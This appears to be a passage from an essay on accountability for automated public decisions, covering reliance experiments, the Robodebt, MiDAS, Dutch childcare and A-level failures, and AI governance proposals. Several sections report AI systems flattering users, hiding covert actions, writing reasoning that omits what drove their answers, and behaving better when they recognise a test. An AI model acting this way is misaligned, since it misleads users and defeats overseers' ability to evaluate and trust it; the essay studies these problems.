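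*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested fluent explanations that sometimes supported a false answer. 308 Americans answered difficult factual questions with help from a language model. An explanation raised their accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2% when the model was right, but lowered it from 21.8% to 17.2% when the model was wrong. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When the model's answer was wrong, 65.3% said they probably would ask one if the answer came without an explanation, compared with 27.6% if it came with one.

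Links to sources worked better. When shown without an explanation, they raised participants' agreement with the model's correct answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and reduced agreement with its wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Earned acceptance should follow this pattern. Participants clicked on the sources only about a quarter of the time, but some who did found that the sources contradicted the model's answer. Inconsistencies within an explanation also helped people catch wrong answers. For example, one explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that showed otherwise.

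Explanations can help people catch errors in some tasks. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from an American law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its mistakes. Those who also saw its explanation corrected 47.5% and agreed with its correct answers more often.

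By contrast, in an experiment with 100 people solving visual puzzles, the group that received written explanations from a language model corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest share of any group. The differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance. In an earlier study of 27 people solving similar puzzles, explanations made participants more confident but no more accurate.

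The difference probably arises because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. The explanations of used-car prices mostly described how the AI had reached its conclusion and added no evidence about the car. If so, telling the mother "we have no record of an eviction notice" would help her, because she has the notice. Telling her "your application resembles those of households that kept their homes" would help much less, because she cannot see the other applications.

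| Task | Participants | Wrong advice resisted without an explanation | Wrong advice resisted with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used-car prices | 240 | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Difficult factual questions | 308 | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Loan applications | 306 | 57% | 29% with a dashboard, 11% with a language model |
| Logic questions | 80 | 27.5% | 47.5% |

The measures differ somewhat. The loan study, for instance, counts only cases in which the participant started with the right answer. But in all of these experiments, people who received explanations still answered incorrectly in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

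An explanation can also make people feel less responsible. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues) reports an experiment in which 200 people classified prices with help from an AI. Greater transparency directly reduced how often they adopted wrong advice. But it also made them trust the AI's competence more and see the AI as more responsible for the decision, and both effects led them to adopt wrong advice more often. This is worrying for public administration, where the law expects the official who signs a refusal to take responsibility for it.

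*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment closest to an official's work. Participants, mostly master's students, decided 30 asylum and residence cases under Dutch rules. Half of the algorithms' suggestions were wrong. On average, participants decided 23.2 cases correctly without an algorithm, 24.7 with an opaque machine-learning system, and 25.8 with a system whose rules they could read.

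Experience made a larger difference. Experienced participants averaged 26.2 correct decisions across the three conditions, compared with 22.9 for the others, but they still missed some of the errors. Many in the experienced group were not trained officials. Janssen and colleagues counted international students as experienced because they had applied for visas themselves. The readable rules were also the actual basis of the system's suggestions, whereas the housing model has no such rules.

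None of these experiments asked participants to judge a decision about themselves, so they are better evidence about caseworkers than about applicants. The mother knows she received an eviction notice, but a caseworker may not know that it is missing from the file. Systems that failed in practice help show what people can do with knowledge of their own cases.

### How four failures came to light

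| System | People affected | Who exposed the problem | Time to correction | What they had to understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | Government lawyers in private, then recipients, advocates and journalists | Over three years from full launch | Average income over a year is not what someone earned in a given fortnight |
| MiDAS, Michigan | About 40,000 people wrongly accused of fraud | Claimants and their lawyers | Just under two years until automatic fraud findings stopped | A discrepancy or an unanswered questionnaire does not prove fraud |
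| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | More than 40,000 parents whom the government later recognised as victims | A lawyer who saw the same thing happen to many families | About five years until the courts changed their approach | Families were losing their whole allowance over small or unproven errors |
| A-level grades, England, 2020 | About 280,000 grades below teachers' estimates | A parent beforehand, then students and schools | Four days after the results | A student's grade depended on how earlier students at the school had done |

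Robodebt compared tax records with the income people had reported when they claimed benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The system divided her income by 26 and used the result, A$1,000, as her earnings for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported no earnings. She then had to repay money unless she could prove the figure wrong, often with payslips from years earlier.

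Lawyers in Australia's social services department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this method did not fit the law, which requires income to be assessed by the fortnight. After the full launch in July 2016, recipients compared the notices with their own records, and advocates and journalists publicised the flaw within months. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that such debts had no legal basis. The government did not appeal to a higher court and kept sending notices. It gave up only in November 2019, when it conceded a Federal Court case that a legal aid organisation had brought for Deanna Amato.

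MiDAS, the Michigan unemployment agency's computer system, made a similar mistake. From October 2013, it spread people's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks and flagged those whose weekly claims did not match. It then sent them a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked because they had found work. If they did not reply in time, the system found them guilty of fraud. The agency could demand the money back plus a penalty of four times that amount, and take both from their wages and tax refunds.

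Lawyers for the claimants, including a law clinic at the University of Michigan, noticed that one client after another faced the same accusation with no evidence behind it. Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped the automatic findings that summer. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the system had decided alone and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong.

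In 2014, the lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed that the Dutch tax authority had stopped the childcare allowance of many families who used her husband's childminding agency. The authority would reclaim the entire allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over minor mistakes such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of a bill. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 of these families. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL, together with two members of parliament, then showed that the problem was much wider. In October 2019, the country's highest administrative court abandoned the interpretation of the law that had supported this all-or-nothing approach. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

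England corrected its A-level grades far more quickly. A week before the results, The Guardian published an estimate that the algorithm would lower nearly 40% of teachers' assessments. Huy Duong, a former medical statistician whose son was waiting for his grades, had worked this out from public information, and the actual figure was 39%. The exam regulator released a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day, but students could see that something was wrong without reading it. The protests that Pamuk describes began at once, and the government replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers' estimates wherever those were higher. Not every lowered grade was a mistake, because many teachers had given generous estimates.

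### Did anyone need to look inside?

To make these discoveries, people needed to know the rule, as with Robodebt, or to see the same result in many cases, as González Pérez did. They didn't need to read computer code, but they did need someone with the power to act on what they found. This supports the view that citizens can hold an automated system to account without understanding its inner workings.

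But Robodebt, MiDAS and the A-level algorithm followed rules that a person had written. The Dutch tax authority also used a self-learning model to choose which benefit applications its staff should check, and outsiders took longer to find its faults. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority reported that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator of risk, which was unlawful and discriminatory. Parents might have suspected this, but they could not see which data the model used, while a regulator with a legal right to examine the files could.

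In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a less visible error in a predictive algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it underestimated Black patients' needs. Black patients made up 17.7% of those with scores high enough for automatic enrolment, and the researchers calculated that without the bias the share would have been 46.5%.

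A patient could not have discovered this from her own treatment. The researchers found it because they had the scores and medical records of almost 50,000 people and knew what the algorithm predicted. They did not need to know how it combined its inputs. Similarly, someone checking the housing model would need to know the scores, what later happened to the families, and that the company had chosen homelessness within a year as its measure of urgent need.

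How quickly the authorities corrected an error depended less on how hard it was to understand than on who knew about it and what they could do. The mistake in Robodebt is easy to understand, and government lawyers had identified it before the scheme started. In the Netherlands, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo in March 2017 that the authority had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the public did not learn of the memo until 2020. English students, by contrast, all received their grades on the same morning, had the support of teachers and newspapers, and faced a government that could reverse its decision in an afternoon.

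*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) argues that transparency is meaningful only if it connects to people's lives and gives them some way to act. Carney's Robodebt rulings illustrate this. He understood the rule, had the authority to decide individual appeals and explained his reasons clearly. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at his level, so other recipients could not cite them, and nobody else had to change anything.

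### The errors nobody found

These cases are a biased sample, because the way an error was discovered can be studied only if someone discovered it. The failures that became scandals were large, and many produced results that people could recognise as absurd. A person who has never committed fraud knows that an accusation of fraud is false, but a family that narrowly misses out on housing support may never suspect a mistake. So these cases show what was enough for someone to catch an automated system's error, but not that ordinary people usually catch such errors.

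Suppose 2,000 of the housing agency's 20,000 applicants are disabled, and the model refuses 85% of them when it would refuse only 70% if it judged their risk correctly. It then wrongly refuses 300 disabled applicants a year. If one in ten of them appeals, those 30 appeals will be mixed in with about 1,400 others and divided among many caseworkers and lawyers, each of whom might see only two or three of the 30. Anyone who compared refusal rates for disabled and other applicants at equal risk would spot the difference at once.

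Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose pooling such experiences deliberately. People who believe a system has harmed them would report it to an organisation, which would look for patterns in the reports, having decided in advance which ones require action. Their model is the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines, where a single case of heart inflammation proves little but an unusual number of cases leads to an investigation. They contrast this with April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users too much. Complaints had spread on social media within days, partly because the examples were funny or alarming. Complaints about a fault that affects few people and makes a dull story would not spread in the same way.

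Pooling reports still depends on people suspecting that something is wrong, and the French experience suggests that few complain about algorithms they do not know exist. Pooling also works poorly for very small groups. If only 40 applicants are refugees with a particular kind of residence permit, the agency would expect to refuse 28 of them at its usual rate. If it refused 32, nobody could tell from one year's figures whether the model was treating them unfairly or the extra refusals were due to chance.

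## Which of these standards still work when the delegate is an AI?

Caseworkers also make mistakes that nobody finds, and the reasons they give are not always the real ones. If the public accepts their decisions anyway, demanding more from a model may be inconsistent.

### Are people any easier to understand?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics of opaque algorithms overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer can say she turned a man down because of his income, but his unshaven face may have influenced her more without her knowing it. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches, and many explained why they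 preferred a face they had just rejected.

Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They think it should resemble the explanations people give each other, in which they describe a few aims and beliefs and leave out the mechanism. When Mary explains why she stayed at home on Saturday, she says she is saving for a house, and nobody asks how her brain produced the decision. A law that allowed only models with inspectable workings would exclude some of the most accurate ones and impose a standard that judges and doctors could not meet.

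In reply, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that people are more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what another person decides, because people design algorithms and can change them. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed on Lion Air Flight 610, killing 189 people. Its stability software relied heavily on one sensor, which malfunctioned. The real fault was a design that let one broken sensor bring down an aircraft, and explaining the crash by saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down would leave that out.

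Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that every model has reasons of the kind people give. An image-recognition model may rely on a combination of pixel values that we have no word for. Other software can approximate the model's behaviour in ordinary language, but nobody can verify that the approximation is faithful. Günther and Kasirzadeh treat the higher standard for machines as a default that other considerations can override.

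In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that people and models may be equally opaque, but thinks human opacity is safer. The hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, whereas those in AI systems vary with their data and goals and change quickly. People therefore know roughly which prejudices to expect from a caseworker, while a model may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. Hill probably overstates how uniform people are. A 2007 study of American asylum decisions found that Colombian applicants in Miami had an 88% chance of winning asylum with one judge and a 5% chance with another. But a local lawyer would have known which judge was more likely to grant asylum.

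The agency cannot give the mother whose application scored 64 even the few sentences that Zerilli and colleagues think anyone should get, so she doesn't need to settle this debate.

### Running the same case twice

In one respect, a model is much easier to check than an official. An auditor can give it two applications that differ in one detail and compare the decisions, as Lazar suggests, whereas a caseworker would remember the first application. To test human employers this way, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters had to send about 83,000 fictitious job applications to large American companies.

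In the housing case, an auditor could remove the disability entry from the applications of all 2,000 disabled people, run them again and compare the results. If the entry raised the refusal rate by five percentage points, she would find 100 more refusals with it than without it, and could identify the families affected.

In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested language models on job applications from candidates who differed only in apparent race or sex. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models' written reasoning gave no hint of this, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed it.

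The auditor still has to guess which details to change. Removing the disability entry leaves in other entries that go along with disability, such as a long gap in employment. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so she may have to run each version repeatedly. Even a consistent model may be predicting the wrong thing. Still, this kind of test requires access to the model but not an understanding of its parameters. Muralidharan and Savulescu also argue that revealing an algorithm's inner workings is not the best way to let people contest its decisions.

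### No career to protect

Tucker's case for independent central banks assumes that officials want the public's respect, but a model has no reputation or career to protect. One advantage is that a model that nobody updates will not start favouring a minister to win promotion. However, a minister can put pressure on the people who update models.

A model's behavior depends heavily on what its training rewarded. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, and it blamed the flattery partly on training that had used people's thumbs-up ratings. The threat of public embarrassment could make the model more candid only by pushing OpenAI to change it.

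Concern for their reputation can still make people who use AI careful. In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a A$440,000 report that it had prepared for the Australian government partly with a language model. An academic had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from the judgment in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case. Anyone could look up the references, so the mistakes were easy to prove. A wrong housing score is much harder to detect, and the company that sold the model risks little if the score is wrong. Tucker's incentive can work here only if a named person answers for the model and outsiders can find its errors.

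### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose caseworkers in three neighbouring cities each wrongly refuse 10% of families in urgent need, and their mistakes are independent. Such a family applying in all three cities has a 0.1% chance of being refused by all three. If the cities all buy the same model, which also wrongly refuses 10% of these families but gives a family the same answer each time, the chance is 10%.

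Using a different company's model for appeals may help less than it seems. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is Goldman's problem of experts who merely repeat each other, except that the models may not detect the repetition.

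Uniformity also makes errors easier to repair. Once someone finds a fault and the company corrects it, the fix covers every later application, whereas fifty caseworkers would each have to change their habits.

### Approval of a model that then changes

A company can replace a model's entire way of deciding overnight, which is a bigger change than an official changing her mind after her appointment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a version of this problem in medical devices. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025. Most use fixed algorithms. If a device will change, its manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes and how it will test them, and the FDA approves the plan along with the device.

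The housing council could likewise approve yearly retraining in advance, within agreed limits on the model's error rates. Such a plan works best for narrow systems, because their possible changes are fairly easy to list. Rost notes that the FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI.

A city that rents a general-purpose model has less control. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after many complained. Businesses that build on such models usually get more notice, but a council could still lose access to the version it approved.

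### Reasons that may not be the real ones

The housing model gives no reasons. The agency could have a language model read the applications instead and write a paragraph explaining each decision, but the paragraph might not describe what produced the decision.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows that a model's fluent account of how it reached an answer can omit the main cause.

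People did much the same with the switched photographs, so this alone does not justify a double standard. But a caseworker who writes that she refused a family because it has relatives nearby has committed herself to a rule, and a lawyer can ask why she helped another family in the same position. She will probably try to be consistent. A language model, by contrast, handles the next application without remembering the last one, unless someone has built the system to keep track.

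### Different behaviour under test

Officials tend to be more careful when an inspector is in the room. Capable AI systems can also behave more carefully when they are being tested, whereas a simple scoring model applies the same calculation to a test case as to a real one. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models acted covertly less often when they recognised that they were being tested, so part of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

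This makes the track records that both Raz and Goldman recommend less reliable, because a good record in tests is only indirect evidence of how a system behaves elsewhere. An agency could mix invented applications with real ones, but a capable model might learn to recognise the invented ones too. Records of real decisions are better evidence, but the agency can collect them only after the system has started affecting people.

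### When specialists cannot follow either

Rost compares six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies, and finds that the kind of opacity changes as systems become more capable. The sentencing tool COMPAS is opaque mainly because its developer keeps it secret, and disclosure would largely solve that. Disclosure helps much less when a system can recognise that it is being evaluated, or when the overseers themselves depend on AI. Rost concludes that even full access to a frontier model's parameters and training records would not be enough to establish how the model will behave.

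Rost rated all six cases alone. The most capable systems also had the weakest institutions, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of capability from those of weak institutions. But people who build the systems report similar difficulties. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Hardwig's argument for relying on experts assumes that some expert has good reasons for her belief, but the public has no such expert to rely on if nobody has good reasons to believe that a system will behave well.

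### Staff who can no longer do the work

A 2025 study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres suggests that people can lose skills quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that experienced doctors carried out without AI, before and after their centres introduced a tool that points out possible growths. The share of these examinations in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall.

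An agency can also stop employing the people who could do the work without the model. Suppose it handles 20,000 applications a year, and a full-time caseworker has 1,500 hours a year to spend on them. If a proper decision takes an hour, the agency would need about 13 caseworkers to work without the model. Checking the model's scores for four minutes per file takes about 1,330 hours, so one caseworker is enough. After a few years with only one caseworker, the agency would have to find and train 12 more before it could switch the model off without leaving families waiting.

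### Testing the standards on the housing model

These differences do not affect every standard equally.

| Standard | Does it work for the housing model? |
|---|---|
| A mandate legislators can explain | Yes |
| A measurable objective | Yes, if the agency measures what its help achieves |
| Reasons a court can review | Yes for the choice of model, no for an individual score |
| Checking by ordinary citizens | No for the scores, yes for how the agency applies them |
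| An informed panel | Yes, if it can run tests and meet again after changes |
| A practical way to revoke | Only if the city pays to keep it |

Tucker's test is whether legislators can explain what they delegate. It applies to AI almost unchanged, because it doesn't require them to explain how the delegate works. A councillor can explain that the model is used to find families likely to lose their homes within a year. The test would be harder to apply if the agency simply told a language model to help families "in urgent need". Every councillor could repeat that instruction, but they would not know which needs the model would classify as urgent.

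The housing agency's results are harder to measure than inflation, because its help changes the outcome the model predicts. A lottery near the cut-off would solve part of this problem. Suppose 1,000 households score between 66 and 74, and the agency chooses 500 of them at random to help. If 50 of the helped households lose their homes and 150 of the others do, the help has saved about 100 homes. The council could then ask whether the money would do more good among households with higher or lower scores.

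It should also track outcomes that the model does not predict. If the old files did not count families who moved in with relatives as homeless, the model will give those families low scores no matter how crowded their housing is. A caseworker with the same target could notice the problem and report it.

Judicial review works for the decision to use the model, which a judge can test as the Supreme Court tested the airbag decision in *State Farm*. For an individual refusal, the judge would have only a score to review, or a paragraph that a language model wrote about it. She could, however, order the agency to run the application again with one entry changed. If the agency says it refused the mother because of her prepaid phone, but her score stays at 64 when a clerk changes the entry to a phone contract, that reason is probably false. Judges seldom have such a direct way to test an official's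 reasons. But the test can't provide a good reason for the refusal, so a caseworker would still have to decide the case from scratch.

The German voting-machine standard fails for the scores, because residents have no equivalent of a paper ballot to check them against. But they could check how the agency used the scores if it gave each applicant a random reference number and published every number with its score and result. The mother could find her score of 64, and any resident could check that everyone with 70 or more got help and nobody below 70 did. This would expose an official who gave help to a cousin with a score of 51, but the mother still couldn't check whether 64 was the right score.

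A citizens' panel could learn some things about the model more directly than it could about a central bank. Its members could invent a family, add an eviction notice or a prepaid phone, and see which changes the score more. The panel would need access to the version the agency uses and the power to meet again when the company changes it. It would learn less from these experiments with an AI agent that can recognise a test, because the agent might behave better with the panel than with applicants.

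Revocation is the easiest standard to satisfy formally, because the council can vote at any meeting to stop using the model. But the vote achieves little if nobody can take over the work right away. The agency could have caseworkers decide a random tenth of the applications without seeing the scores. That would take about 2,000 hours a year, or one or two full-time staff. They would keep their skills, be able to train others and provide a comparison with the model. Every year, the council would have to protect their jobs from a budget committee that sees them doing work a model could do for less.

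### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A city can carry out most of these checks on a model that scores applications, but not on a frontier model that might one day run the whole agency. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation that would place outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, where they could study models before release and see information that companies do not publish. Residents would depend on these evaluators much as they depend on drug regulators.

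The main objection is that the evaluators may not have good enough tests. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect of them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one reason. Companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its abilities are below a dangerous level, but a test can show this only if the model fails it. One remedy the post suggests is to measure models on unsolved problems.

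Having evaluators work inside the laboratory would make secrecy harder, but it would not remove this difficulty or the problem of models that recognise tests. An evaluator who sees the training records can discover that a company trained a model on the test questions, which nobody could learn from the published score. The proposal would therefore help more with opacity caused by secrecy than with behaviour that the laboratory's own specialists cannot predict.

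### A limit on how capable AI may become

Another proposal is to stop AI from getting too far ahead of the people who have to check it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

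Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower for better models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had proposed this a week earlier. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. If *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the text, and its perplexity is *e* to the power of its loss. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options.

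The measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

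One problem with a limit on loss is that it misses what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards them for tasks such as solving problems and writing code. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

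Kaplan also warns that a company could make its model's loss look worse while barely reducing the model's abilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make the same objection with the example of an extremely capable model built without the letter Z. Suppose one piece of text in 200 contains a Z, and the model gives each of those pieces a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Its loss would rise by about 0.23 and its perplexity from 8 to about 10, but it could still do nearly everything it could do before.

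Kaplan still worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Pachocki had already acknowledged some of the weaknesses, including that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and leaves out progress after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing and could be part of a larger scheme, but that other ways of slowing AI development would work better.

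As a mandate, the proposal is very incomplete. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is somewhat harsh, since a limit that moves only when safeguards improve would still restrict companies. But it is fair if the companies decide when the safeguards are good enough.

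Perplexity is a single number, like inflation, but legislators would find it much harder to explain. A voter knows what a 2% rise in prices means, but not what an AI system could do to her at a perplexity of 7 that it could not do at 8. Judging by Kaplan's figures, specialists could not tell her from that number alone. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. A legislature could make that decision by adopting a limit after hearing from people who disagree about it, but an agreement between laboratories would not be a decision by society.

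A limit like this might keep future systems from becoming too capable for specialists to check. It would not help the mother with the eviction notice, because the model that refused her is far less capable than any system the limit would stop.
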